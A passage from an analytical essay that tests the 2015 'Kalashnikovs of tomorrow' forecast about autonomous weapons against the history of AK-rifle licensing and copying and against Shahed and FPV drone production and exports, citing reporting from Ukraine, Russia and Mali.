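# What the spread of cheap small arms predicts about autonomous weapons proliferation

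## The claim that autonomous weapons will be the next Kalashnikovs

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Kalashnikov is an assault rifle that the Soviet army adopted in 1949. Armies, guerrillas, militias and criminals around the world have carried it since, and many states besides Russia have made it or something very like it. The term "AK-type rifle" covers the original, licensed versions, copies and close derivatives. The two weapons have little in common as machines, but people compare them because of the rifle's proliferation, meaning the spread of the rifle, and of the ability to make it, to more states and groups.

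The best-known version of the comparison is in an open letter of July 2015, which the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among the early signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) has since gathered more than 34,000 signatures. The signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", and they predicted that without one such weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Their forecast contains four claims that evidence can support or contradict:

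1. If any major military power pushes ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race is all but inevitable.
2. Autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no expensive or scarce raw materials.
3. They will therefore become cheap and common, and all significant military powers will mass-produce them.
4. Sooner or later they will reach the black market, terrorists, dictators and warlords.

The signatories present these as a chain, but any link can fail without the others. For the arms race, Dasdan's working paper on coordination failures, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2026), cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides rapidly escalated drone production and use during international talks on weapons governance. That was certainly a race, and the talks did not slow it. It is weaker evidence for the mechanism in the letter, in which one major power moves first and the others follow,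 because an invasion started this race and Ukraine was not a major military power when it began.

The claim about materials leaves out finished parts and software. A drone needs nothing as hard to get as enriched uranium, but it does need engines, navigation units and chips, and an autonomous one also needs trained software. The claim about mass production has a similar limit, because being able to produce a first cheap model doesn't ensure that it stays useful against an enemy who adapts. In November 2026 *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, described how Russia's jet-powered mini cruise missiles had outpaced Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones. It attributed the speed of such changes to engineering capability that a country builds over years.

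The prediction about terrorists and warlords has no date, so their failure to obtain the weapons by any given year cannot refute it. One signatory, introducing the letter in The Conversation, conceded that a ban would not stop terrorists and other small groups, but said they would have to develop the technology themselves because nobody would be selling it. The same article contains the remark that a few lines of code would turn a self-driving car into a weapon. These two points are in tension, because the easier the conversion is, the less a group loses when it cannot buy the finished product.

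### Simpson's reply

In *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, Tom Simpson answered the letter on the day it was released. Simpson, a former Royal Marines commando and an associate professor of philosophy and public policy at Oxford, agreed that the world would be better if these weapons never existed, and expected that the simpler kinds could be in the wrong hands within 20 years. But Simpson did not think Western governments, universities and companies should therefore give up developing them. He argued that a world without war would be better too, yet it is not wrong for a country to prepare for war.

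Simpson also argued on military grounds that small automated weapons might attack in swarms of hundreds, and that a defender would need a swarm to stop them. Whether the software targets machines or people is a minor difference, so a ban on "offensive" weapons alone would have no clear boundary. A self-imposed ban makes sense only if rivals also keep to it. Simpson thought this perhaps achievable for high-end systems, which involve few actors and have factories and test programmes that outsiders can see, but deeply implausible for technology that people can build in a basement. The reply therefore favoured serious work on domestic and international arms control over a ban on development.

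Simpson asked why the Kalashnikov, and not the American M16, was used for so much of the killing in small wars, and attributed this mostly to geopolitics. The Soviet Union armed the insurgents it favoured, and after its collapse the rifles turned up in failed states and dictatorships. If that is right, a cheap weapon gets from an arms factory to a warlord only if a government supplies it or loses control of it. But Simpson's point about basements suggests otherwise, since a group that can build its own weapon needs no patron. The case for most controls depends on which account better describes drones, which is an empirical question.

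Other writers have applied the comparison to weapons that need not be autonomous. Defense One's *Will Kalashnikov's New Drone Be the AK-47 of Indirect Fire?* (2019) used it for the KUB, a small drone from the rifle's own manufacturer that crashes a 3-kilogram warhead into a target more than 40 kilometres away. The Week's *When war hits home* (2026) compared the AK-47 to the Shahed-136, an Iranian attack drone, because both make force available to many more users. CTC Sentinel (2025), the journal of the counterterrorism centre at West Point, made a similar argument without mentioning the rifle, saying that affordable, accessible and adaptable drones give air power to states and non-state actors alike. These comparisons are about price, reach and supply, and a drone can fit them even if a person makes every decision to attack.

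### The rifle and the drones

An assault rifle fires a cartridge of intermediate power from a detachable magazine, and its user can choose between single shots and automatic fire. Soviet infantry in the Second World War had relied mainly on bolt-action rifles, which were accurate at long range but slow to fire, and submachine guns, which fired quickly but used pistol ammunition that was of little use beyond short range. An assault rifle can do most of what both weapons did. The Week attributes the AK's influence to its low price, its durability and the wide licensing of its production.

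A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small drone whose pilot sees through its onboard camera, usually with goggles. Hobbyists raced FPV drones before soldiers fitted them with explosives. The military version is often a one-way attack drone, meaning one built to destroy itself on impact. Its weak point is the radio link, which jamming can cut in the last seconds of an attack. Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable to avoid this.

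The long-range one-way attack drone is a much larger machine. CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136* puts the Shahed-136 at about 3.5 metres long and 200 kilograms, with a speed of roughly 180 kilometres an hour. OSMP, an online munitions reference, gives an estimated cost of $20,000 to $50,000 and the nickname "the poor man's cruise missile". According to Bondar (2026), the model that Russia first received from Iran in 2022 carried a 118-pound warhead and followed a preprogrammed route. It navigated by satellite signals, backed by an inertial unit that tracked the drone's own motion when the signals failed. The drone is most lethal against fixed targets. Russia now builds its own version, the Geran, and the United States and China have both produced drones based on the same design.

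The basic Shahed is the drone that most resembles the Kalashnikov in price and spread, but it is outside the class of weapons that the 2015 letter was about. The letter's definition excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which people make all the targeting decisions. The Shahed flies to a place that somebody chose before launch, so it is hard to treat as proof of the letter's forecast.

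### From remote piloting to autonomy

The kinds of drone now in use differ in who or what chooses the target and who or what steers the last part of the flight.

| Step | Choice of target | Steering at the end | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | A person | The pilot, by radio or cable | An ordinary FPV drone |
| Preprogrammed flight | A person, before launch | A navigation unit, towards a fixed place | The basic Shahed-136 |
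| Terminal guidance | A person, during the flight | Software, towards the object that person marked | An FPV drone with an Underdog module |
| Autonomous weapon | Software or a sensor, after activation | Software or a sensor | A drone that searches for an oil-storage tank and strikes it unaided |

*The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) is the fullest public account of terminal guidance. C. J. Chivers spent 18 months visiting manufacturers, test ranges and front-line units to report it for The New York Times. One episode shows why armies want the technology. Near the village of Borysivka, Russian jammers had defeated two ordinary FPV drones sent against a warehouse. The third attempt used a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. After the pilot and navigator agreed on the building, the pilot flipped a switch to turn on terminal guidance. The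 drone lost its signal on the way down but still hit the warehouse wall.

Underdog, a module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics sells for other makers' drones, also divides the work between pilot and software. The pilot flies most of the route, marks an object on the screen and approves the attack, and the software then follows the object. Early versions could handle the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 this had grown to 2,000 metres. In a demonstration that Chivers watched, a drone chased a moving car for half an hour and closed in each time, whatever the driver did. The conditions were easy, with daylight, low speeds, no obstructions and only one vehicle in view.

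These systems had spread quickly within one war. According to The New York Times, a manufacturer's pamphlet credited Bumblebees with more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, and NORDA had supplied over 50,000 Underdog modules by the end of that year. Both figures come from the makers, and the number of modules supplied doesn't show how many strikes were carried out. But the Times also reported that drones under full human control were still far more abundant and caused most battlefield wounds. Soldiers who worked with the new systems found them brittle and less accurate than a skilled pilot. No publicly known drone automated every step of a mission, although some could already identify a target without human involvement at the end of a flight. The software in the table's oil-tank example, made by the Ukrainian company X-Drone, is of this kind.

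Reports from 2026 show wider use of AI in drones but disagree about how autonomous the last step of an attack is. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reported that dozens of Ukrainian units were using one AI-powered model, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which NPR calls autonomous, and that Russia also deploys AI-enabled drones. An opinion column in The Straits Times, *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), went further, saying that Ukrainian Hornet drones reportedly hit supply routes around Mariupol "without human intervention" in June. In November, Poda's *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (2026) described AI helping Russian drones pick their own targets.

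In September, however, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, though a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them was plausible within a few years. The Ukrainian news agency УНН likewise reported that month, in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), that AI helped drones navigate and recognise targets but could not yet fully replace the operator.

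Some of the disagreement is about wording. The column describes the Hornets as programmed to lock on to targets, which leaves open whether people had picked those targets beforehand. McAuliffe's judgement is about the battlefield as a whole, so it is compatible with a few autonomous strikes. On this evidence, remote piloting, preprogrammed flight and terminal guidance were in regular combat use by late 2026. Drones that choose their own targets had probably seen some use, but the public record does not show that they had become routine.

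Turning a weapon with terminal guidance into an autonomous one may also take little work. In GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015), Russell described a weapon with a switch between two modes, one that needs a person's approval before it kills and one that does not. If the only difference is a setting, an inspector cannot detect it by examining the airframe. Chivers made the related point that talented coders anywhere could copy and modify inexpensive Ukrainian systems that let a person override the software. A state or armed group that acquires terminal guidance may therefore already have much of what it needs to build an autonomous weapon.

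An AI targeting system is software that a headquarters uses to find, rank or propose targets from collected data, and it need not be part of any weapon. A pilot can fly a drone by hand at a target that software suggested, so an army can depend heavily on AI without owning any autonomous weapons. AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) reports that a senior Ukrainian official expected the larger change to come from joining AI systems into networks that speed up battlefield decisions.

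### Why definitions differ

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sort existing definitions into two groups. The broader group, which they call the standard view, includes the US Department of Defense's definition. It covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, even if an operator is watching and could step in. An expert group at the United Nations has agreed on similar wording for lethal systems, adding that the weapon must be able to engage a target in a way that causes loss of life.

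The narrower definitions require much more. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The strict definition made that an easy promise to make. The ministry has since softened its wording. Lundgren and Wood object to such definitions because they settle in advance whether autonomous weapons exist. They also criticise the broad definition, which doesn't require AI and includes decades-old weapons such as missile-interception systems, anti-radiation missiles and even landmines. They propose a basic definition to which users add terms for the purpose at hand, since a treaty lawyer and a test engineer need different things from it.

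Whether autonomous weapons have already spread as the rifle did therefore depends on the definition. They spread long ago under the broad definition, which includes landmines, but there may be none under the British wording of 2017. The letter's example was an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria, and there is little evidence that anyone uses one routinely. Cheap one-way attack drones have spread fast and in large numbers. They have a pilot or follow a preset route, and increasingly they have terminal guidance. Their record is a fair test of what the signatories expected about materials, mass production and black markets, but it is evidence about weapons that choose their own targets only to the extent that those weapons spread through the same channels.

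## How governments spread the rifle, and how they spread drones

The Soviet state chose the Kalashnikov's design in a secret contest, built the rifle in state factories and decided which other governments could have it. Those decisions may explain why it spread, or it may have been so cheap and reliable that it would have spread anyway. If governments were the main reason the rifle spread, their factories, licences and gifts are the best guide to where drones will go next.

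### Soviet policy and the rifle's design

C. J. Chivers argued in *The Gun* (2010; HistoryNet carries an adapted version) that policy did more than design to spread the Kalashnikov. He writes that most accounts credit a revolutionary design that was simple, rugged and dependable, and he accepts part of this. The rifle rarely jammed because its heavy moving parts had enough energy to push through dirt and carbon, and conscripts and guerrillas could master it quickly. In Vietnam it proved far superior to the M16. But the design was finished by the late 1940s, and when Stalin died in 1953 only one plant, in the Urals, was making the rifle.

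In Chivers's account, the spread began when Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, started using weapons to win and keep allies. The Soviet government first sent finished rifles and later granted the right to make them. China was the first country to receive that right. In 1951 the Soviet army had agreed to give China the specifications of eight types of weapon, but it withheld the AK, which was still in early production. By 1956 a factory in Beian was making a Chinese version, the Type 56. North Korea received the technology by 1958, and Soviet military aid later equipped a plant in Egypt.

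The Warsaw Pact, which the Soviet Union formed with its European satellites in 1955, added several more producers. Its members agreed to a unified command, and a secret memorandum that autumn made their commanders responsible for supplying weapons of the accepted, meaning Soviet, pattern. A common rifle and cartridge would simplify training and supply in a war with NATO. Central plans set the output of subsidised plants in Bulgaria, East Germany, Hungary, Poland and Romania, so the plants could keep making rifles after their own armies had enough. Chivers argues that they produced more than anyone outside a socialist police state would need or want.

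Production figures allow a rough test of this argument, because Western companies also licensed their rifles widely. FN Herstal of Belgium helped at least 15 manufacturers make its FAL. Heckler & Koch of Germany licensed the G3 to manufacturers in 15 countries, according to *Multiplying the Sources*, a 2007 study by the Small Arms Survey, a Geneva research centre. Wide licensing alone did not produce numbers on the Soviet scale. *Global Development and Production of Self-loading Service Rifles* (Jenzen-Jones, 2017) estimates total production at about 8 million G3-type rifles and 5.5 million FAL types, against at least 76 million AK types.

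The FAL and G3 are imperfect comparisons for the AK because they fire a more powerful cartridge, which makes automatic fire harder to control. The American AR-15 family, which includes the M16, is more similar to the AK and had a superpower's army as its main customer. Together with the related AR-10, it reached about 13 million rifles. Unlike all of these rifles, the AK had a group of state factories that did not need to find buyers.

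Chivers therefore better explains why there were so many rifles, but the design helps explain what happened to them afterwards. Earlier machine guns were so heavy and complex that they needed a crew, and often draught animals, so mostly governments used them. One person could carry an AK and a few hundred rounds, hide the weapon under a blanket and keep it working with little training. Soviet policy would have armed far fewer guerrillas and militias if the surplus weapons had been harder to use.

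### The terms of the Soviet licences

The Soviet Union gave production licences only to its closest allies. According to Small Arms Survey, an ally first had to buy the finished weapon in large numbers. The two governments then recorded the licence in an exchange of letters attached to a military cooperation agreement. Most licences were royalty-free, because the Soviet government wanted influence more than income. The licensee could produce only for its own needs, and needed Soviet permission to export the weapon to a third country or modernise it. Some licences also had an end date.

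While the alliance lasted, Moscow could use these terms to decide how far the technology spread. With Soviet permission, Bulgaria passed its licence on to Algeria and Tanzania, Hungary to Malta and Mozambique, and Romania to Zimbabwe. But Moscow's leverage was political, because an ally that broke the terms risked its relationship with the government that protected and supplied it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its former allies still had the factories but no longer faced that risk.

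After 1991 the Russian army bought fewer weapons, so its suppliers came to depend on exports. They had to compete with surplus rifles from the former Soviet Union and its allies, and with new exports from former licensees. The Russian government says that most of the old licences have expired. Bulgaria's expired around 1999, but its factory kept making the rifles.

Russia had few legal means of stopping this. Izhmash, the maker of the original rifle, did not patent the design until 1997, and its patents cover only later modifications and apply only in countries that recognise them. According to the Survey, production know-how, "once transferred, cannot be retrieved".

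A contract in Iraq shows how little the Soviet-era agreements restrained former licensees. In 2003 the US administration there held a tender for small arms for the new Iraqi army, and Bulgarian State Arsenals won an order for 40,000 Kalashnikovs at about $65 each. The order was worth $2.6 million, less than the roughly $6 million to $10 million cost of the new production licence that Russia thought the Bulgarians should have had. Russia regarded such exports as a violation of the agreements. In the negotiations that followed, the former licensees generally agreed to pay royalties but refused a Russian veto over their sales, which they thought would give Russia an unfair commercial advantage. Russia might recover some money, but not the veto, which had been the only limit on where the rifles went.

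Chivers describes the US military as one of the largest known buyers of Kalashnikovs since 2001, because it gave out tens of thousands of them in Afghanistan and Iraq. A government that wants to arm a partner quickly will often buy the weapon the partner already knows, from whichever manufacturer is producing it.

### How many rifles there are

Nobody has a full count of AK-type rifles. Jenzen-Jones cites 2015 research by Armament Research Services, a consultancy he directs, and considers its total of at least 76 million conservative. The researchers combined worldwide estimates with figures for individual countries and models. They used producers' public numbers when available, and updated old numbers based on the size of the country's army and its recent purchases. For some producers they had no information, so they made a cautious guess from the size of the armed forces and the number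 of older rifles those forces had held.

Other estimates range widely. Chivers gives as many as 100 million, a Russian media report of 2013 gave 150 million, and a United Nations document of 1997 gave 30 to 55 million. The estimates differ partly because the older ones miss many years of production, and partly because of what they count. The figure of 76 million includes derivatives with substantial changes, such as the Israeli Galil, and a stricter count would be lower. But much of the disagreement must come from the countries that publish nothing, where careful guesses can differ by millions. The totals count all rifles produced, including those that have since worn out or been destroyed.

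Russian sources put current production at around a million a year. At that rate, the 2015 total of 76 million would have grown to about 87 million by the end of 2026. The rate is somewhat doubtful, because the Small Arms Survey estimated production of all military small arms in the early 2000s at 700,000 to 900,000 a year. Civilian sales may explain some of the gap. Russian manufacturers also had a motive to choose a high figure, since they were campaigning against unlicensed producers and a larger world total made their losses look larger.

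### Iran's sale of the Shahed to Russia

Russia received its first Shaheds as finished weapons, just as Soviet allies had first received rifles. About two months after the earliest version appeared in Ukraine, a Russian delegation went to Iran to finalise a $1.75 billion deal for production in Russia, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. The site was Alabuga, a special economic zone in Tatarstan founded in 2006 to attract investors, including Western ones. The first version had an Iranian satellite receiver, navigation unit and warhead.

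Iran, unlike the Soviet Union, charged for the technology. The $1.75 billion price works out to about $290,000 for each of the 6,000 drones in Alabuga's contract with the Russian military. That is more than five times the estimated cost of a finished Shahed, so Russia was presumably paying mostly for the ability to make more. Iran also gained politically. In June 2023 John Kirby, then spokesman for the US National Security Council, said that Russia was giving Iran "an unprecedented level of military and technical support" in return, according to a CSIS analysis of the factory.

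Alabuga soon needed its Iranian licensor much less. Iran Watch's *Alabuga Drone Plant*, citing estimates by the Institute for Science and International Security, reports that by April 2024 the plant could make the airframes and most components itself. By then it had supplied about 4,500 drones, well ahead of a schedule that ran to September 2025, and was making almost 20 per working day, or a little over 400 a month.

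Output has since multiplied. In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia was making about 3,000 of the newer Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones a month, whose jet engines help them outrun Ukraine's cheap interceptors (Aris, 2026, *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors*). Two months later BlackSeaNews' *Китай допоміг Росії вийти на виробництво щомісяця у Алабузі* put Alabuga's monthly capacity at over 3,500 jet-powered drones and over 3,000 of the older petrol-engine type, together some 15 times the rate of April 2024.

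The comparison is between capacity and actual output, and the recent figures come from Ukraine, which has an interest in drawing attention to the threat. Leaked papers from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, provide a partial check. According to *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026), they describe a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan that could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise production of Shahed-type drones by 78% by 2029. If both numbers describe the same increase, the starting point is about 36,000 drones a year, or 3,000 a month, which matches the Ukrainian figure for petrol-engined drones.

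Some of the trade may now run in the other direction. *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* (Kyiv Post, 2026) reports in its headline that Russia has begun re-exporting to Iran. If so, Russia went from buyer to supplier less than four years after the first Iranian deliveries, probably because it was a large industrial state and the war gave it strong reason to hurry.

### Russian drones in Mali

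Mali is the clearest case of Shahed-type drones reaching another war through Russia. Its military government is fighting Tuareg separatists and jihadist groups with the help of Africa Corps, a force of around 2,500 under the Russian defence ministry. On 18 May 2026 rebels shot down a Garpiya-A1, a Russian version of the Shahed. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner called this the first confirmed use of the type in the Sahel, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia used Shahed drones in Africa for first time* (2026). In July the investigative group Bellingcat and the magazine Jeune Afrique matched footage of two more attacks to the northern villages of Inafarak and Talahandak.

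Africa Corps has brought these Shahed-type drones into a new war, but so far it does not appear to have handed them over. *Africa Corps runs Mali's long-range drone war with Russian systems* (Military Africa, 2026) reports that, under its agreement with the Malian government, Africa Corps operates the aircraft and drones it brings. The Sentry, an investigative organisation, concluded that "targets are in fact approved by a foreign power". Mali's army also carries out its own drone strikes, and *A Recurring Pattern* (Vandermeersch, 2026) presents evidence against the government's claim that they are precise and hit only terrorists. Keeping control of the Shahed-type drones is a more cautious policy than Khrushchev's, which supplied other governments with rifles and then factories.

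It may also be a form of advertising. Justin Lynch, managing director of Conflict Insights Group, a US research organisation, said that Africa Corps had turned Mali into "a sales pitch for suicide drones". The group found that air and drone strikes in Mali rose from just under seven a week to nearly 16 after an insurgent offensive in April, and that deaths from the strikes rose from just under 25 a week to more than 60. It regards the Lancet, another Russian one-way attack drone, as the most significant addition, and identified at least 10 strikes in which Africa Corps used the Lancet together with a surveillance drone (The Straits Times, *Russia's Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase*, 2026).

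Lynch's remark is an interpretation, and the group did not report any sale, but Russian official media have publicised the results. In October the government newspaper, Российская газета, described a Geran strike in Mali, filmed by Africa Corps, and credited Russian drones and aircraft with a significant part in the recapture of the city of Kidal. Its article *Освободили Кидаль* (2026) opens by noting that Russia is using the Geran over a growing area.

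### Ukrainian production and foreign money

Ukraine makes far more drones than Russia makes Shaheds, because most of Ukraine's are small. Dasdan cites production of about 2.2 million in 2024 and a forecast of more than 4.5 million for 2025. The forecast is several times the highest estimate of annual AK production. But rifles last for decades and accumulate, while an FPV drone may be gone within days of delivery, so a country can make millions of drones a year and still have a small stockpile. Many drones are also wasted. By one account that Dasdan quotes, about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because of jamming or because the target is out of range.

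That failure rate is a strong commercial argument for terminal guidance, and foreign governments have begun to pay for it. In July 2026 the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall and Auterion, a Swiss-US software company, began delivering 50,000 Shrike drones to Ukraine's armed forces. Germany is funding the order. The Shrike is an ordinary FPV drone, but in Germany the companies fit it with Skynode S, a hardware and software package that adds terminal guidance. Auterion says the package works against moving targets, and without a radio link or satellite navigation (Rozouvan, 2026, *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*).

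The order equals only about 1% of the number of drones forecast for Ukraine in 2025, but it is large for terminal guidance. It roughly matches the number of Underdog modules that NORDA Dynamics had supplied by the end of that year. A person still chooses each target, so the Shrike is not an autonomous weapon.

This resembles the Iraqi tender of 2003 in that a wealthy government is paying to supply a partner's army with a weapon that army already uses. The industrial arrangement differs from Soviet licensing, which sent know-how from the centre of an alliance to its dependants. Here the country at war supplies the drone, a foreign company supplies the guidance, and the two are joined in a third country. When the order is complete, Germany as well as Ukraine will have experience of fitting guidance to cheap drones, and Auterion will still own a product it can offer to other customers.

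In March 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry also opened its battlefield data to partners who want to train AI models, which has no equivalent in the history of the rifle. The ministry's stated aim is to make drones and other combat systems more autonomous, and Dasdan cites the move as part of the technological competition with Russia. A partner that trains a model on this data gains some of the benefit of Ukraine's combat experience without receiving any weapons.

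### Chinese parts and Turkish aircraft

China was the first foreign country to make the AK, but it has contributed to the spread of the Shahed mainly by selling components. The Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, judges that Russia could not keep up its present rate of production without them (Ukrinform, *ISW says Russia cannot maintain Shahed drone production pace without Chinese components*). The institute also reports a new Shahed production line at a plant in Izhevsk, in addition to Alabuga. BlackSeaNews likewise credits Chinese help for the figure of 3,000 petrol-engined drones a month. Selling parts requires no alliance, licence or public decision to arm anyone, and many of the parts have civilian uses. These sales give China a large influence on how many drones Russia can build, with much less responsibility for where the drones go than the Soviet Union accepted when it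 licensed a rifle plant.

China and Turkey also export finished military drones. The best-known models, such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 and the Chinese Wing Loong, are reusable aircraft that carry missiles or bombs and need ground stations and trained crews. Governments buy them in small numbers and try not to lose them. They have spread air power to many states that could not afford a modern air force, but they are a poor analogy for the Kalashnikov, which spread because it was plentiful and needed almost no support. Dasdan mentions one of the more ambitious newer Turkish designs, the jet-powered Kızılelma. Its manufacturer says it can taxi, take off, cruise and land autonomously, but none of these functions involves choosing a target.

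### Whether the factories will outlast the war

Russia's investments at Alabuga look permanent. Kyiv Post reported that satellite images show the site grew by 340 hectares in the year to May 2026, adding hangars and dormitories for foreign workers. The defence ministry wants more capacity, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says* (2026), although nobody outside knew in August what the newest buildings were for. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga* (2026) also describes about 42,000 square metres of underground workshops.

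None of this proves that Russia is planning for exports. The underground workshops are a defence against Ukrainian strikes, and officials may be building a carbon-fibre plant that reaches its full effect in 2029 simply because they expect a long war. But governments' intentions had little effect on the spread of the rifle. The Warsaw Pact planned its factories for a war with NATO that never came, and its former members supplied other people's wars after the alliance dissolved. If the fighting in Ukraine stops, plants able to make tens of thousands of long-range drones a year will lose most of their orders at once. Russian rifle makers turned to exports when they were in that position in the 1990s.

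Two differences between drones and rifles suggest a smaller flood of surplus weapons than the one that followed the Cold War. First, the war consumes drones almost as fast as factories make them, whereas armies at peace stored their rifles for decades. A drone exporter would have to keep producing, with a steady supply of Chinese parts, and could not rely on selling old stock. Second, drones go out of date quickly. A Type 56 rifle from 1956 was still useful 50 years later, but by August 2026 Russia had stopped making the Geran-3, an earlier jet-powered drone.

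Whether a drone is obsolete depends on the enemy, however. The film that Российская газета described shows fighters in Mali firing small arms at an approaching Geran, and the tracer rounds doing it no harm. Other rebels had brought one down in May, but the rebels in Mali do not have Ukraine's interceptors. The slow petrol-engined model would be good enough for a government with similar opponents, and it is the one Russia will need least as it moves to jet-powered models.

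Russia is probably building production capacity that will outlast the war, and the older Shahed types are the most likely to be sold abroad. Ukraine's capacity to produce FPV drones is less likely to last, because the makers depend on wartime budgets and foreign donors and have to change their designs constantly. The skill of designing and guiding cheap drones may survive there instead, and it is easier to move to another country than a factory.

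## Copying weapons without permission

A government that refuses to sell or license a weapon can still lose control of the design, because others can copy it. Unlicensed production is manufacture without the design owner's permission, including production that continues after a licence expires. It was common for rifles. How common it becomes for drones depends largely on how much of a drone a copier can make without buying parts.

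### The 2007 count

The fullest count of licensed and unlicensed production is Small Arms Survey's, published in 2007. The Survey searched open sources, up to the end of August 2006, for military small arms and light weapons designed in one country and being made in another. One producer making one foreign model generally counted as one case. The Survey classed a case as licensed only if a source used the word "licensed" or "licence", as unlicensed only if a source used an explicit term such as "unauthorized copy", and as unclear otherwise.

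The study found 212 cases of countries acquiring foreign weapon designs. Seventeen countries owned the original designs and 52 acquired them. Twelve of the owners also made foreign weapons. Production was licensed in 121 cases (57%), unlicensed in 51 (24%) and unclear in 40 (19%). The unlicensed share was therefore between 24% and 43%, depending on how many of the unclear cases were unlicensed. China was the producer in 17 of the 51 unlicensed cases, and only one of its 24 acquisitions clearly had a licence.

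Soviet designs account for most of the unlicensed production. They make up 82 of the 212 cases, of which 22 were clearly licensed, 33 were unlicensed and 27 were unclear. About three quarters of the other 130 cases had a licence. The main reason, as described in the previous section, is that former Soviet allies kept their factories running after their licences expired. The method may exaggerate the contrast a little, because Russian officials and companies were complaining publicly about unlicensed Kalashnikovs at the time. That gave sources more reason to describe production as unlicensed when the design was Soviet than when it was, say, Belgian.

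The number of cases is also a poor guide to the number of weapons. To estimate the latter, the researchers used known output in ten licensee countries to calculate an average of roughly 10,000 weapons a year per licence agreement, then multiplied that by the 55 cases that involved military rifles and carbines. The result was 530,000 to 580,000 weapons a year, or 60% to 80% of estimated world production. This assumes that an unlicensed factory makes about as many rifles as an average licensee, which could be very inaccurate for a country with an arms industry as large as China's. But even if the true figure were much lower, a large part of the world's supply would still have come from factories that had not designed the weapons they made.

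### How producers managed without a licence

Many unlicensed producers, like Bulgaria's Kalashnikov factory, started with a licence and kept producing after it expired. A producer can also exceed the quantity its licence allows. Venezuela's licence for the AK-103, a modern Kalashnikov, ran for ten years and allowed no more than 25,000 rifles a year, but such a limit works only if the licensee respects it or somebody checks.

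Reverse engineering, which means taking a weapon apart to work out how to make it, needs no earlier cooperation with the original maker, and one specimen can be enough. Jenzen-Jones describes how the Hanyang Arsenal in China obtained an American Browning M1917 machine gun that had been seized from a travelling arms dealer. The arsenal had its own copy in production by October 1921.

Other producers change the design slightly and call it new. Croatia's APS95 rifle draws heavily on the Israeli Galil, itself a derivative of the Kalashnikov. In 2005 Mexico announced that it would make the German G36 rifle under licence, which required $45 million of government investment. The army then calculated that it could develop and produce its own rifle for $4.4 million. The rifle it chose, the FX05, looks almost exactly like the G36. Mexico's defence ministry and Heckler & Koch, the G36's maker, both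 said that the FX05 was not a licensed version. When the Survey went to press, Heckler & Koch was investigating whether Mexico had copied parts of the firing mechanism.

Copies can also be copied. The Chinese state company Norinco copied the American M16 as the CQ, and Iran then copied the CQ, both without a licence. If a design's owner keeps a weapon from one country, that country can still copy another country's copy. China has even sold licences for designs it had copied, so a Chinese licence does not show that the original designer agreed. Bangladesh makes the Chinese Type 81 under licence. The Survey traces the Type 81 to unlicensed copying of the Kalashnikov, although the Soviet Union had originally helped China to make AKs.

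### The Russian share, and what "unlicensed" means

Articles about the Kalashnikov often state that Russia makes only 10% to 12% of the world's AK-type rifles. Jenzen-Jones attributes the figure to Russian media reports of statements by Izhmash, the Russian manufacturer. Izhmash also described all the remaining rifles as unlicensed copies, which cannot be right because Russia had licensed Kalashnikov production in India and Venezuela. A 2013 Russian media report put the unlicensed share much lower, at about half of the rifles made by 2009.

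The 10% to 12% share may still be roughly correct. Kalashnikov Concern, the successor to Izhmash, reportedly made 150,000 AK-type rifles in 2014, which would be 15% of the million that Russian sources say are made worldwide each year. But both the share and the total come from Russian sources with an interest in the figures, so it is safer to conclude only that Russia had become a minority producer of its own rifle.

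Unlicensed production can be legal. The Survey's labels show whether the design's owner agreed to production, and a factory without a licence may have its own government's full approval. Such copying was lawful in early 20th-century Spain, where, Jenzen-Jones explains, a patent became void if its owner did not start production in the country within three years. The major foreign gunmakers had no Spanish factories, so local companies copied Smith & Wesson, Browning and Mauser handguns, and supplied hundreds of thousands of copies to the French army during the First World War.

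At a United Nations conference in 2006, Russia argued that "illicit" manufacture should include production without a licence or under an expired one. According to the Survey, enforcing licensing rights might reduce the number of weapons made, but would do little to keep them from dangerous users. Licensed production can be just as worrying. In 1991, for example, as civil war was breaking out in Yugoslavia, a French company licensed a pistol to the Serbian manufacturer Zastava.

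### Gunsmiths in Darra Adam Khel

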